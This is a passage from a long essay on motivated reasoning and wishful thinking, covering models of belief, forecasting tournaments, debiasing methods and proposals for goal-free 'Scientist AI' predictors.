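But this prediction seems to depend on leaving out the pleasure that Brunnermeier and Parker describe. The analyst can enjoy looking forward to success only if she expects it, so this pleasure raises the value of only the optimistic belief. Rigoli's values are supposed to include every incentive for accepting a hypothesis. If they include this one, his model predicts optimism after all.

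### How to test the model against plain Bayesian updating

An experimenter could give everyone the same evidence and vary only how bad it would be for them to hold a mistaken belief, as the orchard experiment did. Plain Bayesian updating predicts no change in their beliefs, while Rigoli's model predicts that they will avoid the worse mistake. If desire instead raised the prior probability of whatever people wanted, their beliefs should depend on which outcome they preferred, even when both mistakes were equally bad.

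Another test uses the backfire effect, in which people become surer of a belief after hearing a message against it. Rigoli imagines two women, Mary and Sarah, who hear a liberal politician warn about climate change. After the speech, both unconsciously put the probability of climate change at 0.7. For Sarah, accepting either hypothesis is worth 5 if it is true and 2 if it is false. Accepting climate change is therefore worth 4.1 to her and rejecting it 2.9, so she accepts it. Mary hates to agree with liberals. If that lowers the value of accepting climate change by 2, accepting it is worth only 2.1 to her, less than the 2.9 for rejecting it, so she rejects it.

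In a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, Americans who followed messages from the other political side on social media for a month became more committed to their own side, especially if they were conservative. Other studies haven't found such a backfire effect, and some researchers doubt that it exists.

Rigoli says that models without motivation can't explain the backfire. This goes too far, because someone who thinks a politician is usually wrong could reasonably take her support for a claim as evidence against it. A better test would use a speaker whom people dislike but consider well informed. Rigoli predicts that the backfire will depend on how much they dislike her and not on how reliable they think she is. He also predicts that her support will make people less willing to accept a claim they already believed.

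Confirmation bias is a weaker test, because plain Bayesian updating can explain it too, as it could the results of the enzyme studies.

The model measures confidence as a difference in value, so doubling all the values would double a person's confidence without any new evidence. It therefore needs another step to predict the probabilities that people state, which most of the relevant experiments measure.

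It also doesn't explain well why people can't be bribed into believing things. Rigoli considers a woman offered a billion dollars to believe that Putin is the president of the United States. He argues that she wouldn't believe it, because values have an upper limit and even a billion dollars can't outweigh the evidence. But if being right is worth 5 to her and the limit is 10, the bribe can still outweigh that. The limit prevents this only if being right is worth nearly as much to her as anything could be. Kunda's view that people need seemingly reasonable grounds for what they believe explains this case more easily.

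### Did the bias evolve because it helped?

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues against the general claim that people reason this way to help them persuade others, though it accepts that this explanation fits some cases. For example, someone who promised to pick up their partner at 6 pm may stay two hours longer for an interesting conversation. Convincing themselves that this was justified may make it easier to convince their partner. But someone playing *Civilization* late at night has no one else to persuade, and people who make excuses instead of apologising usually end up worse off.

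Supporters of the persuasion account could reply that people practise their excuses even when nobody is listening, or that a habit that evolved for arguments now operates all the time. One commenter added that getting others to go along with an obvious lie can show status. The post's answer to such explanations is that nobody would have predicted the *Civilization* case from the persuasion account.

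The post also argues that a bias can survive evolution without being useful. Humans were probably only just intelligent enough to develop civilisation, since otherwise earlier ancestors would have done it. Human brains have also been changing quickly, and people still differ widely in mental abilities that would have mattered for survival. This suggests that evolution hasn't had time to fix every fault. The post proposes that motivated reasoning is a harmful side effect of a recent, useful change, such as the ability to plan far ahead.

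These arguments show only that the bias could be a fault. The claim that the bias is recent also needs evidence. According to the post, finding similar reasoning in many other mammals would be a much stronger sign that the bias is useful. Byrnes replied that he saw no evidence either way and asked how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse had ever engaged in motivated reasoning.

Byrnes thinks we need no special explanation for why evolution left the bias in place, just as we need none for why people can't fly. He sees the bias as a result of how the brain plans, which is by searching for thoughts that seem good. This method generally works very well, and there may be no better one. Evolution may have had no practical way to remove the bias without replacing the whole method. If he is right, the bias doesn't have to be useful itself, because it is a side effect of something useful. It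 could also be very old and would probably occur in other mammals.

Another commenter pointed out that the two views are compatible, because a conflict between short-range and long-range planning could also be too hard to remove. Persuasion could still have affected how the bias developed under either view. People already inclined to believe pleasant things may have gained more from some of those beliefs than from others, and evolution could have strengthened the ones that impressed other people.

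The account based on pleasure is harder to reconcile with evolution. Schwardmann and van der Weele ask why a desire for pleasant beliefs would have survived, since feeling good about the future doesn't by itself help anyone have children. Brunnermeier and Parker argue that the optimists in their model are hard to exploit because they are less biased when mistakes would do more harm. They add that many economic situations favour people who take more risks, and that happier people tend to be healthier. These arguments make it plausible that optimists could survive, but they don't show that optimism spread because it was pleasant.

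Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose a different social explanation, which Rigoli also discusses. They think reasoning evolved for discussion, and that people who reason badly alone can reach accurate conclusions by arguing with one another. Rigoli expects groups to do this only if their members strongly want to be impartial. Someone could test this by paying some groups for accuracy and the members of other groups for winning the argument.

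### Whether a useful belief is a justified one

A woman offered a billion dollars to believe that Putin is the American president has an excellent reason to want to believe it, but no reason to think it's true. The same applies to smaller rewards. A person who expects an interview may benefit from thinking that she did well on a test, but the interview isn't evidence about her score. If she learned that expecting the interview had raised her estimate by four points, she should lower it by four points.

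Antill's self-fulfilling beliefs may be an exception, because holding them helps make them true. None of the four benefits generally makes a belief true. Confidence that leads to extra work comes closest, but the analyst who stays late because she believes her chance is 0.6 still has only a 0.5 chance.

Even if a bias helped our ancestors, it may not help people now. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite studies in which overconfidence led traders to lose money, chief executives to make bad mergers and entrepreneurs to invest in worse projects. Someone who talks herself into a high opinion of her abilities for an interview may still hold it when she decides how much of her savings to put into a business.

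## Predicting first and choosing second: the proposed separation

Before someone puts her savings into a business, she needs to estimate its chances without letting her hopes influence the estimate. *Separating Prediction from Goal Seeking*, a short post from March 2026, proposes a general method. She should first predict what each course of action would lead to, regardless of what she wants to happen, and only then use her preferences to choose. The author claims that mixing the two steps makes people worse at both predicting and getting what they want.

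Levine's repaired planner already separates prediction from preference, because a programmer can hold its model of the world fixed. A person has to keep the two apart with her own attention, which her wishes also influence.

### Intending and trying

The post treats a mind as a collection of parts with preferences about how the world should be. *On Goal-Models*, an essay it links to, suggests that a goal is the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how one wants the world to be. An architect who dreams of a great cathedral, for example, has a detailed picture of the building and how its parts fit together, but may have no formula for scoring other buildings. If minds do store goals this way, that would help explain how someone could mistake a picture of what she wants for a picture of what will happen.

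To decide what to do, a person imagines the futures that different actions might lead to. She also has to guess how she would behave in those futures, and the author thinks people have a self-model that quickly supplies an answer. The post uses "intention" in a special sense, to mean simulating these futures with as little bias as possible and then choosing only the present step. The person leaves later choices to her later self, who will know more.

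A footnote suggests how the simulation might work. The mind could run its world model many times, picking an outcome at random wherever it is uncertain, and count how often each result occurs. Suppose the analyst imagines 1,000 versions of her week. The sales figures arrive by Wednesday in 400 of them, and she finishes the report in 240 of those. The figures arrive late in the other 600, and she finishes in 60 of those. She finishes in 300 of the 1,000 versions, so she estimates her probability of finishing at 0.3.

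The post contrasts intention with "trying", which means putting pressure on the simulation itself. One form of trying is "clinging", or choosing which futures to simulate according to whether one likes them. If the analyst can't bear to imagine the figures coming late, she will simulate only the 400 good weeks. She succeeds in 240 of them, so her estimate is 0.6. She has judged those weeks correctly but left out most of what could happen. The author suspects that the easiest way to avoid imagining a bad future is to rate it improbable or safe to ignore.

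Clinging would also leave her unprepared. Calling the sales department on Monday might get her the figures sooner, but she has no reason to call if she assumes they will arrive on time.

Another form of trying, which the author calls "instrumentalizing", is fixing on an outcome and arranging someone else's incentives so that they more or less have to help bring it about. For instance, the analyst might threaten to complain to her colleague's boss unless he sends the figures by Wednesday, and then count on getting them because her plan requires it. The author thinks such pressure produces ineffective collaborators and can fail badly if they resist. The alternative is to negotiate openly, with both sides knowing what each will do if they can't agree, which would give the analyst a better idea of whether the figures were coming.

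The author advises people to be willing to model everything, including very bad outcomes, and to watch for a feeling of forcing or pushing. They can then track how often that feeling leads to trouble. They can keep their preferences as long as their world model can run separately from them.

The author describes these claims as "mostly empirically observed rather than rigorously justified". The observations come from the author's own mind and from other people, and the post reports no experiment. The post also gives the impression that groups that work this way tend to be dramatically more effective. That may be true, but groups that are doing well probably find it easier to face bad news, so success could lead to clear thinking as well as result from it.

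### The Friday report, step by step

The post doesn't set out a procedure, but its definition of intention suggests one:

1. List the actions available now.
2. Predict what each would lead to, including what you would do later.
3. Write the predictions down and stop adjusting them.
4. Decide how good each result would be, and choose.

So far the analyst has considered working alone to the end and asking for an extension today. If her manager would still grant an extension on Wednesday, she could also start work and decide then. This option shows why it can help to leave a later choice to one's later self. The extension is worth 50. If the figures have arrived by Wednesday, her chance of finishing will be 0.6, which is worth 60, so she should carry on. If they haven't, her chance will be only 0.1, which is worth 10, so she should ask for the extension.

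| Action today | Prediction | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone to the end | 0.3 chance of finishing | 30 |
| Ask for the extension | Certain to get it | 50 |
| Work until Wednesday, then decide | 0.4 chance of carrying on with good prospects, 0.6 chance of asking for the extension | 54 |

Waiting is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54, so it is slightly better than asking today. But this assumes that she will really ask on Wednesday if the figures are late. She may have become attached to finishing alone by then, or be embarrassed to ask. If r is the chance that she presses on regardless, waiting is worth

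0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (50 − 40r) = 54 − 24r

This falls below 50 once r is more than one in six. If she has often pressed on when she should have asked for help, she should ask today.

Philosophers discuss a similar problem using a character called Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't, because he always puts things off. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) begins instead with "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. If r is close to zero, the analyst is in a happy case and waiting is her best option.

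If she takes the post's advice to trust her future self to mean that r is zero, she puts a flattering assumption into a simulation that was supposed to be unbiased. But she doesn't have to treat her bad habits as fixed. She could book a meeting with her manager for Wednesday morning, which might make her more likely to ask. Booking it is an action she can take today, so it belongs on the list.

Predicting one's own conduct gets harder as a plan gets longer. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* noted that predicting the future self exactly requires searching the whole tree of possible later choices, which can take a lot of computation. The analyst has only one later choice to consider, but someone planning a business has hundreds and will have to rely on a rough impression of what she usually does.

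### How a wish can get into each step

The procedure protects only predictions about actions on the list. If the analyst dislikes asking for help, she may never think of the extension, however carefully she forecasts the other options. The blind spots described in *managed vs unmanaged agency* would cause the same problem.

In the second step, she can still choose which possibilities to imagine and when to stop. Asking the same questions about every option and spending about the same time on each would help. She should also describe outcomes in terms that someone else could check. Byrnes points out that words like "roadblock" and "flourishing" already express disapproval or approval. Writing "the report is in my manager's inbox by 5 pm on Friday" instead of "the week goes well" leaves her no room to decide later what she meant.

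The third step fails if she re-estimates only the numbers she dislikes. Suppose her estimates of her chance of finishing alone are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Each estimate has about a 9% chance of exceeding 0.5. If she makes up to five independent estimates and stops as soon as one exceeds 0.5, she has about a 38% chance of getting the answer she wants. The bias comes from her stopping rule, not from the individual estimates. She could avoid it by changing a number only when she has learned something new, or by re-estimating all the numbers together.

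A wish that can't alter the probabilities may alter the values instead. With her chance fixed at 0.3, the analyst could decide that finishing alone is worth 170 rather than 100 because it would impress everyone. Working alone would then score 51, just enough to beat an extension today. She might have sincerely discovered what she cares about, but she should be suspicious if she changed the value only after seeing that her favourite plan scored lower. Writing down the values before the probabilities would prevent this, though it might also strengthen her wishes just before she makes her forecasts.

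The optimizer's curse also remains, since it can occur even when no wish influences any estimate. Waiting until Wednesday leads by only 4 points, which an error of a few percentage points in her forecasts could explain.

An organisation can separate predicting from choosing more completely than one person can. A manager could ask someone in another department to forecast the report without telling him which answer she hopes for. He might know less about the work, but he couldn't lean toward a result if he didn't know which one anyone wanted.

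### Asking whether the opposite could be true

The advice to accept reality is hard to follow because it doesn't tell the analyst what to think about. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a more specific instruction in *Considering the opposite*. They proposed that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs, a fault Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier.

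Researchers ran two experiments with 150 people. One looked at how people judge new evidence on social issues, as Lord's earlier study of capital punishment had done, and the other at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

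The instruction to "predict without regard to what you want" may achieve little by itself if it works like an instruction to be unbiased. The analyst would probably do better with a question she can answer. For example, when she dismisses a late report because a colleague was ill that week, she could ask whether she would have dismissed an early report because a colleague had been unusually helpful.

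These experiments concerned opinions and impressions, so they test a cure for confirmation bias more directly than one for wishful thinking. *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested the same remedy on numerical estimates. In anchoring, people's estimates end up too close to a number they have just seen. The researchers think the number brings to mind facts that fit it. Similarly, the simplest explanation of the analyst's 0.6 is that her early reports came to mind more easily than her late ones.

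In Mussweiler and colleagues' first study, which used experts in a realistic setting, listing arguments against the anchor reduced its effect. In the second, they found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive. This suggests that listing counterarguments shifts an estimate in the other direction without removing the anchor's effect, so an analyst who was already accurate might become too pessimistic after listing reasons why she could fail.

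The remedy doesn't always work for plans. When Newby-Clark and colleagues had students imagine worst cases for their assignments, the students' predictions barely changed. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) cites a review that found mixed effects at best for methods of reducing confirmation bias. Arguments against a forecast may help mainly when they bring up facts the person already believes.

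### Looking up similar cases

Reference-class forecasting gives the analyst facts that are harder to dismiss than an imagined disaster. Three of her last seven reports were on time, or 43%. That figure is rough because the sample is small, and it is higher than 0.3, but it still favours the extension over working alone to the end.

Her wishes can affect which cases she counts as similar. If she excludes two of the four late reports as unusual, three of the remaining five are successes, which gives 60%, the figure she started with. MacDonald's students did something like this with their earlier puzzle times. The analyst should therefore decide which cases are similar before looking at the results or, better still, have a colleague decide.

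According to Chang and colleagues, earlier studies found that teaching people to use reference classes reduced neglect of base rates (how common something is in general) more than warning them about it did. Their review suggests this pattern is general. Lectures about bias are cheap but seem to be the least effective way to reduce it, and people do better when they also learn what to do instead.

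### Training and scoring forecasters

The largest tests of such training come from forecasting tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two, which ran between 2011 and 2013. Participants made forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012, and could update each forecast until the question closed.

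The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. For a question with two possible answers, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and saying 50% always earns 0.5. If an event has a true chance q and someone forecasts p, her average score will be

2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)²

The first part depends only on the event. The second is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by giving the probability she believes. If the true chance is 0.3, the analyst would score 0.42 on average by forecasting 0.3, and 0.60 by forecasting 0.6.

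In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to different kinds of training and different ways of working. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed, and some worked in teams of up to 25. The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to use reference classes, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence and confirmation bias. These are the average scores in the middle two weeks of questions that were open for at least a month:

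| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Over the whole year, both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. The reported test statistics convert to modest gaps of about 0.2 standard deviations between scenario training and no training, and a further 0.14 between probability training and scenario training. This fits the planning studies, where using past results helped more than imagining how things might go wrong.

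Working in a team improved accuracy more than training did. Team members could share news and criticise each other's reasoning, and people who commented more tended to be more accurate. However, the teams had also received extra training in how to work together, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from criticism.

In the second year, probability training again improved accuracy overall, but in the first week of a question, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones (0.40 against 0.38, where lower scores are better). Some of the "untrained" people had received scenario training the year before, so the comparison may understate the benefit of probability training.

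The researchers also put 60 of the best forecasters from the first year into five elite teams, which scored 0.19 in the middle weeks of a question, against 0.28 for ordinary trained teams. The elite forecasters' success didn't fade, as it would have if they had just been lucky. But they were chosen for their past performance, so the result doesn't show how much other forecasters would gain from joining such a team.

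Chang and colleagues followed the training through two more tournaments. In each of the four years, the training took no more than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training, which is impressive for such a short course. Two features of the study make this result harder to interpret. The analysis included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the trained and untrained groups may no longer have been fully comparable. From the third year, the course also advised people to choose questions on which they had an advantage, which could improve their average scores without making them better at any particular question.

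The course combined many lessons and changed from year to year, so the result can't be credited to reference classes alone. Chang and colleagues say future work should find out which lessons mattered.

A gain of this size might not change the analyst's decision. If training improved her average score by 10%, from 0.60 to 0.54, her forecast would fall only from 0.6 to about 0.55, and working alone would still seem better than the extension. The 6 to 11% gain is an average, and people with large biases might gain more, but the tournament results don't guarantee it.

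They also don't show that training reduces wishful thinking. The researchers didn't randomly assign forecasters a reason to want Berlusconi to stay or go, and few forecasters could have influenced the outcome. The participants were also unusually well educated, since all had at least a bachelor's degree and almost two thirds had some postgraduate education. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a later study of 743 participants, found that accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time and that open-mindedness, cognitive ability, political knowledge, training and teamwork helped predict it.

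Scoring could backfire when people forecast their own work. An analyst who cared only about her Brier score could get a perfect one by forecasting that she was certain to be late and then deliberately being late. The tournaments avoided this by asking about world events. They also paid people a fixed amount for taking part and rewarded accurate forecasters with a place on a leaderboard.

### Asking people who want to find the flaws

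An analyst who considers the opposite has to search for something she doesn't want to find. A red team gives that search to people who want it to succeed, so Byrnes would expect them to keep looking after the plan's designer had stopped.

This replaces one wish with the opposite wish. In the earlier example, eight problems each had a 14% chance of making the report late, which left a 0.30 chance of avoiding them all. A red team might find all eight but, wanting to impress, put each at 25%. The chance of avoiding them all would then seem to be

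0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10

This is far too low and might persuade a manager to abandon a good plan. The red team's list of problems is likely to be more reliable than its probabilities, so someone with no stake in either answer should estimate how likely each one is.

Byrnes argues for red teams on the basis of motivation and gives no measurements of how well they work. The tournament teams are only loosely comparable to red teams, because their members all wanted accurate forecasts and nobody had the job of attacking a plan.

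### Making it pleasant to find one's own mistakes

Someone planning alone has to act as her own red team. To make this easier, Byrnes suggests making the idea of being wrong less unpleasant and the habit of checking for errors more attractive.

For the first, he recommends some practices popular among LessWrong readers. One is to keep your identity small, so that fewer beliefs feel like part of who you are. Another is to leave yourself a line of retreat by working out beforehand how you would cope if a belief turned out to be false. The analyst, for example, might imagine asking for the extension and realise that her manager wouldn't mind. A third is the "Litany of Tarski", a short recitation about wanting to believe whatever is true.

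For the second, he suggests attaching good feelings to thoughts such as "I'm the kind of person who always brainstorms why my plans might fail". Imagining the benefits of the habit can help, and so can spending time with people who admire it.

If the values of thoughts add up, as he assumes, this could work as follows. The thought of a late report was worth −5 to the analyst, so she dropped the question of how it might happen. Suppose a line of retreat raises the value of that thought to −2, and her pride in checking adds 3. The total is now +1, so she keeps looking.

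Separation is meant to keep desire out of prediction, but Byrnes's remedies use one desire to oppose another. On his account they have to, because a person will only pursue a line of thought that seems worthwhile to her. She therefore couldn't carry out the four-step procedure unless something made it attractive. His remedies could supply the motive for separating prediction from preference, and the procedure would give her specific steps for doing it.

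Using desire this way also has risks. A person who takes pride in finding flaws may start to see flaws that aren't there, like the red team that put every problem at 25%. She may also come to care more about seeming open-minded than about being right. *On Goal-Models* suggests that people choose goals and plans to fit their self-image, and avoid evidence that might contradict it. If so, someone who thinks of herself as good at admitting mistakes could become reluctant to notice when she fails to admit one. A written record of forecasts and results would help with both problems, because it would show errors in either direction.

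Byrnes reports no experiments on these remedies. The finding that open-minded people forecast better is encouraging, but it is a correlation and doesn't show that praising people for open-mindedness would make them more accurate.

### How to test the separation itself

Controlled experiments on considering the opposite and on probability training didn't test whether it helps to finish predicting before starting to value and choose. The central claim of *Separating Prediction from Goal Seeking* therefore still rests on its author's observations.

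A test could ask people to forecast, from the same records, whether strangers will finish various projects on time. Each participant would be given a bet on some of the projects, with the side chosen at random. One group would learn their sides before forecasting, and a second group only afterwards. The difference between the two groups' forecasts would show how much the wish distorted them. A third group would know their sides from the start but follow the procedure, writing down their forecasts and fixing them before thinking about money. If the procedure works, their forecasts should resemble the second group's.

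The third group might do better just because the procedure made them slow down. A fourth group should therefore know their bets and spend the same time on their forecasts, but be free to think about the money and revise their numbers whenever they like.

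## Objections to a complete separation

In the betting experiment, the researchers would choose the records, define what counts as finishing on time and ask only about strangers. Nobody would have to decide when they had seen enough evidence. Outside an experiment, a forecaster has to make these choices herself, and it is hard to see how she could if she didn't care about anything. If she can't, prediction and preference can't be completely separate.

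### Something has to choose what to look at

Byrnes raises this problem for artificial minds, though his argument seems to apply to people too. He calls it "pretty watertight":

1. Either a mind can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking, for example by picking out the most informative things to learn, or it can't.
2. If it can, its desires affect what it looks at, so it will be at least somewhat prone to motivated reasoning.
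3. If it can't, it will never realistically do innovative science as well as people do.
4. So any mind that can do such science will let its desires affect its beliefs to some extent.

The second premise comes from his account of how valence controls attention, as with the man who reads fifty stories about violent socialists. The third is a guess about engineering. Byrnes accepts that someone could build a general AI whose desires don't affect its beliefs, but he expects it to be much less competent or much slower to learn. In 2023, he gave the language model GPT-4 as one example of a mind that can't direct its own thinking. The more capable models released since don't settle the question, because developers often train them with rewards as well as on text, which may give them some ability to direct their own reasoning.

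*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) in effect rejects the third premise. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without wanting anything from it. One part would generate cause-and-effect theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained to sort things into categories with accurate probabilities isn't, but it would have a preference if its training gave one category twice as much weight as another.

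Suppose a program like this learned from reports like the analyst's, 30% of which were on time. With equal weights, its best forecast is 0.3. If its training counted every on-time report twice, its best forecast would be

2 × 0.3 / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 0.46

This is the same sort of error as wishful thinking, and it comes from a preference the programmers may not have noticed they were adding.

An ideal predictor would have no preference about the effects of its answers, and it couldn't choose an answer for those effects, because its starting assumptions and data would determine a single correct probability for each question. It could predict what an ambitious person would do without sharing the ambition.

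A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), adds the condition that, in training, developers must never reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. It also proposes changing what the predictor learns from, since a system that imitates human writing may pick up human goals. The predictor would usually learn that someone made a claim, not that the claim is true. For example, "the project is going well" would become "the project's manager said on Monday that it was going well". The predictor would then have to estimate whether the project really was going well, as one possible explanation of why the manager said so.

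A predictor might still acquire a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to cause serious harm, because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. They calculate an upper limit on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor by multiplying the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy by the most that training could increase that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 100 times more common, the chance would be at most 1 in 10,000. They don't have real figures for either quantity, and their argument that both are small is partly informal. The result also doesn't rule out a mild bias toward good news that never adds up to a disaster. Neither paper shows that the design it describes would work as well as a system with goals.

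In the 2026 design, people or separate computer code, not the predictor, would decide what to investigate, and their goals would be open to inspection. If a learned component chose the searches, it would have to judge each one by whether it made the predictions more accurate, whatever the search found. Inquiry therefore needs direction, but a preference for accuracy can provide it.

This arrangement wouldn't fully protect the analyst from her own bias. If she asked an honest predictor about only three of the eight problems that could delay her report, its answers would be correct and she would still end up too optimistic. She might also show it only the reports she finished early. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to model how observations are chosen, so it could allow for her selection if it had information about how she made it. Otherwise the biased sample could distort its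 predictions too.

Byrnes seems right about people, since the desires that make a person want to finish a report also influence what she reads. He hasn't shown that a system which keeps prediction apart from preference must be much less capable, though nobody has shown that it would be equally capable. He doesn't think the bias that desires cause has to be severe, because he expects a smart enough AI to see that accurate beliefs are useful and to learn habits that correct for it.

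### Concepts that already contain approval

Even someone who looks at all the evidence has to describe it, and the concepts she uses may already reflect what she likes. Valence controls which thoughts continue, but Byrnes thinks the brain also senses it, much as it senses hunger or the position of the body. This gives him a second argument that desire affects belief:

1. The brain forms concepts by grouping things that seem similar.
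2. How good or bad something seems is one of the features it uses to judge similarity.
3. People use these concepts to describe the world and make predictions about it.
4. So their descriptions and predictions can contain valuations that they haven't noticed.

Some concepts depend on valence more than others. People can like sparrows and dislike hummingbirds while agreeing that both are birds. But someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology is more likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Someone may use "cult" to mean a close-knit group that has a shared ideology and that she dislikes. Byrnes sees nothing wrong with this unless she insists that the word describes the group independently of how she feels about it. He notes that checklists for identifying cults never include that the group is bad.

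He suspects that the brain works this way because people need a picture of the world mainly to make decisions, and grouping things by whether they are worth seeking or avoiding helps them decide. *Valence & Normativity*, an earlier post in the same series, describes the valence of a concept as a learned rule of thumb. Someone who likes the moon will tend to like plans that involve it. The rule helps her judge plans quickly, but it doesn't tell her whether any of them would work.

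The best-known evidence that feelings affect factual judgements comes from research on the "affect heuristic", the use of a general good or bad feeling about something to answer specific questions about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) starts from the finding that people who think a technology has large benefits usually think it has low risks. The paper argues that this is puzzling because risky activities should tend to have large benefits, since people would have banned the ones that were risky and useless.

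If people judge risk and benefit by consulting the same feeling, they should do so more when they are in a hurry. In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and solar power. About half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation across students between rated risk and rated benefit. The average correlation was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without it.

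The effect of time pressure was less clear when the researchers looked at each student's ratings across the items. The average correlation was −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In a second experiment, students read short passages arguing that the risks or benefits of a technology were high or low. When a passage raised their estimate of the benefits, it tended to lower their estimate of the risks. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022) and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risks and benefits.

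Byrnes accepts the results but doubts that they show an error in anyone's beliefs. People often ask what sounds like a factual question to find out whether someone approves of something. A student asked how beneficial food preservatives are to society may instead say whether she thinks they are good overall. If so, she has misunderstood the question and may still have separate beliefs about risks and benefits.

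Finucane and colleagues had a similar worry, that people in an earlier study had carefully weighed risks against benefits and reported the net result on both scales. They tested this by putting people under time pressure, which left less opportunity for careful weighing, and the correlation became stronger. This is good evidence against careful weighing but weaker evidence against Byrnes's explanation, because people in a hurry may also be more likely to misread a question.

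Efendic and colleagues also found evidence that the relationship can depend on a mood unrelated to the technology. This suggests that feelings influence the answers, but mood might also affect the answers of people who thought they were being asked for their general opinion. A better test would ask people to estimate something countable, such as how many people in a million will go to hospital because of a certain preservative, and pay them for accuracy. If people who disliked the preservative still gave higher estimates than others, and had no better information about it, misunderstanding the question would be an unlikely explanation.

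Using a feeling as evidence isn't always a mistake. If a company makes excellent mufflers, its tires are probably good too. Byrnes imagines a world in which murderers tend to wear purple shirts. People there would come to dislike purple shirts, and that dislike would be a useful clue about anyone wearing one.

Suppose that half of the analyst's colleagues are reliable, and that she has a good feeling about 70% of the reliable ones and 40% of the others. If she has a good feeling about a new colleague in the sales department, the chance that he is reliable rises from 0.5 to

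0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.64

She would be wrong to ignore her feeling about the colleague, because it comes from experience of people like him, but she could easily count it twice. If she likes him only because someone told her about his good record, and she has already used that record to reach 0.64, counting the feeling as well would wrongly take her to about 0.75. Her hope that the sales figures will arrive is not evidence that they will, because she would hope for them just as much if he never sent anything on time.

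The analyst probably can't remove all value judgments from her concepts, and she would lose useful information if she did. She can still ask questions whose answers don't depend on her feelings, such as when the report reached her manager. Bengio and colleagues do something similar when they turn "red is the best color" into a statement about who said it. The analyst's values explain why she asks about the report, but they don't have to affect the answer.

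### Choosing what one predicts

The analyst's own future actions are harder to predict neutrally because she also chooses them. Philosophers including Paul Grice and J. David Velleman have held that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If they are right, when she decides to ask for an extension she also predicts that she will ask, and she makes that prediction by considering what is worth doing. At least one of her predictions would then properly depend on her preferences.

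Davidson gave a counterexample to this view of intention. A man writing on a stack of paper and carbon sheets presses hard because he wants to make ten legible copies. He doubts he is succeeding, but if all ten are legible, he has made them intentionally. So it seems possible to intend something without believing it will happen. But someone who decides to ask for an extension usually expects to ask for it.

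The separation already allows P(a), the probability of the agent's own action, to depend on her preferences, but a difficulty arises when the evidence suggests that she won't do what she intends. Suppose a woman promises her partner that she will give up smoking, although she knows that most people who try to quit start again. Her promise seems insincere if she expects to start again, but she seems to be ignoring the evidence if she expects to succeed.

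Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that a smoker who promises to quit can rationally believe she will keep her promise. In his view, whether she smokes is up to her, so she should settle whether she will quit by considering whether she has good enough reasons to do so. If she relied on statistics instead, she would be treating her own conduct as something that merely happens to her. On this view, a stranger who knew everything she knows could reasonably expect her to fail while she reasonably expects to succeed. This conflicts with the idea that a well-informed stranger would share any sound forecast.

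Marušić seems right that a person can't decide what to do just by predicting what they will do. But the smokers counted in the statistics also had good reasons to quit, and many of them sincerely meant to. The smoker needs a reason to think her intention will last longer than theirs did.

The disagreement matters when other decisions depend on the promise. Suppose the analyst promises to ask for an extension on Wednesday if the sales figures are late, but she has broken four of her last ten promises of this kind. Waiting until Wednesday is better than asking today only if the chance that she will break her promise is below one in six. Even if a sincere promise requires her to believe that she will ask, she shouldn't rely on that belief when her record gives her good reason to ask today.

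Marušić's argument also applies only to things that are up to her, such as whether she asks for an extension, and not to whether the figures will arrive.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. Suppose a town is raising money to save its cinema, and residents will contribute only if the local newspaper gives the campaign at least a 50% chance of success. The chance is 80% if they contribute and 20% if they don't. Either figure would be accurate if the newspaper printed it, because residents would contribute after reading 80% and keep their money after reading 20%.

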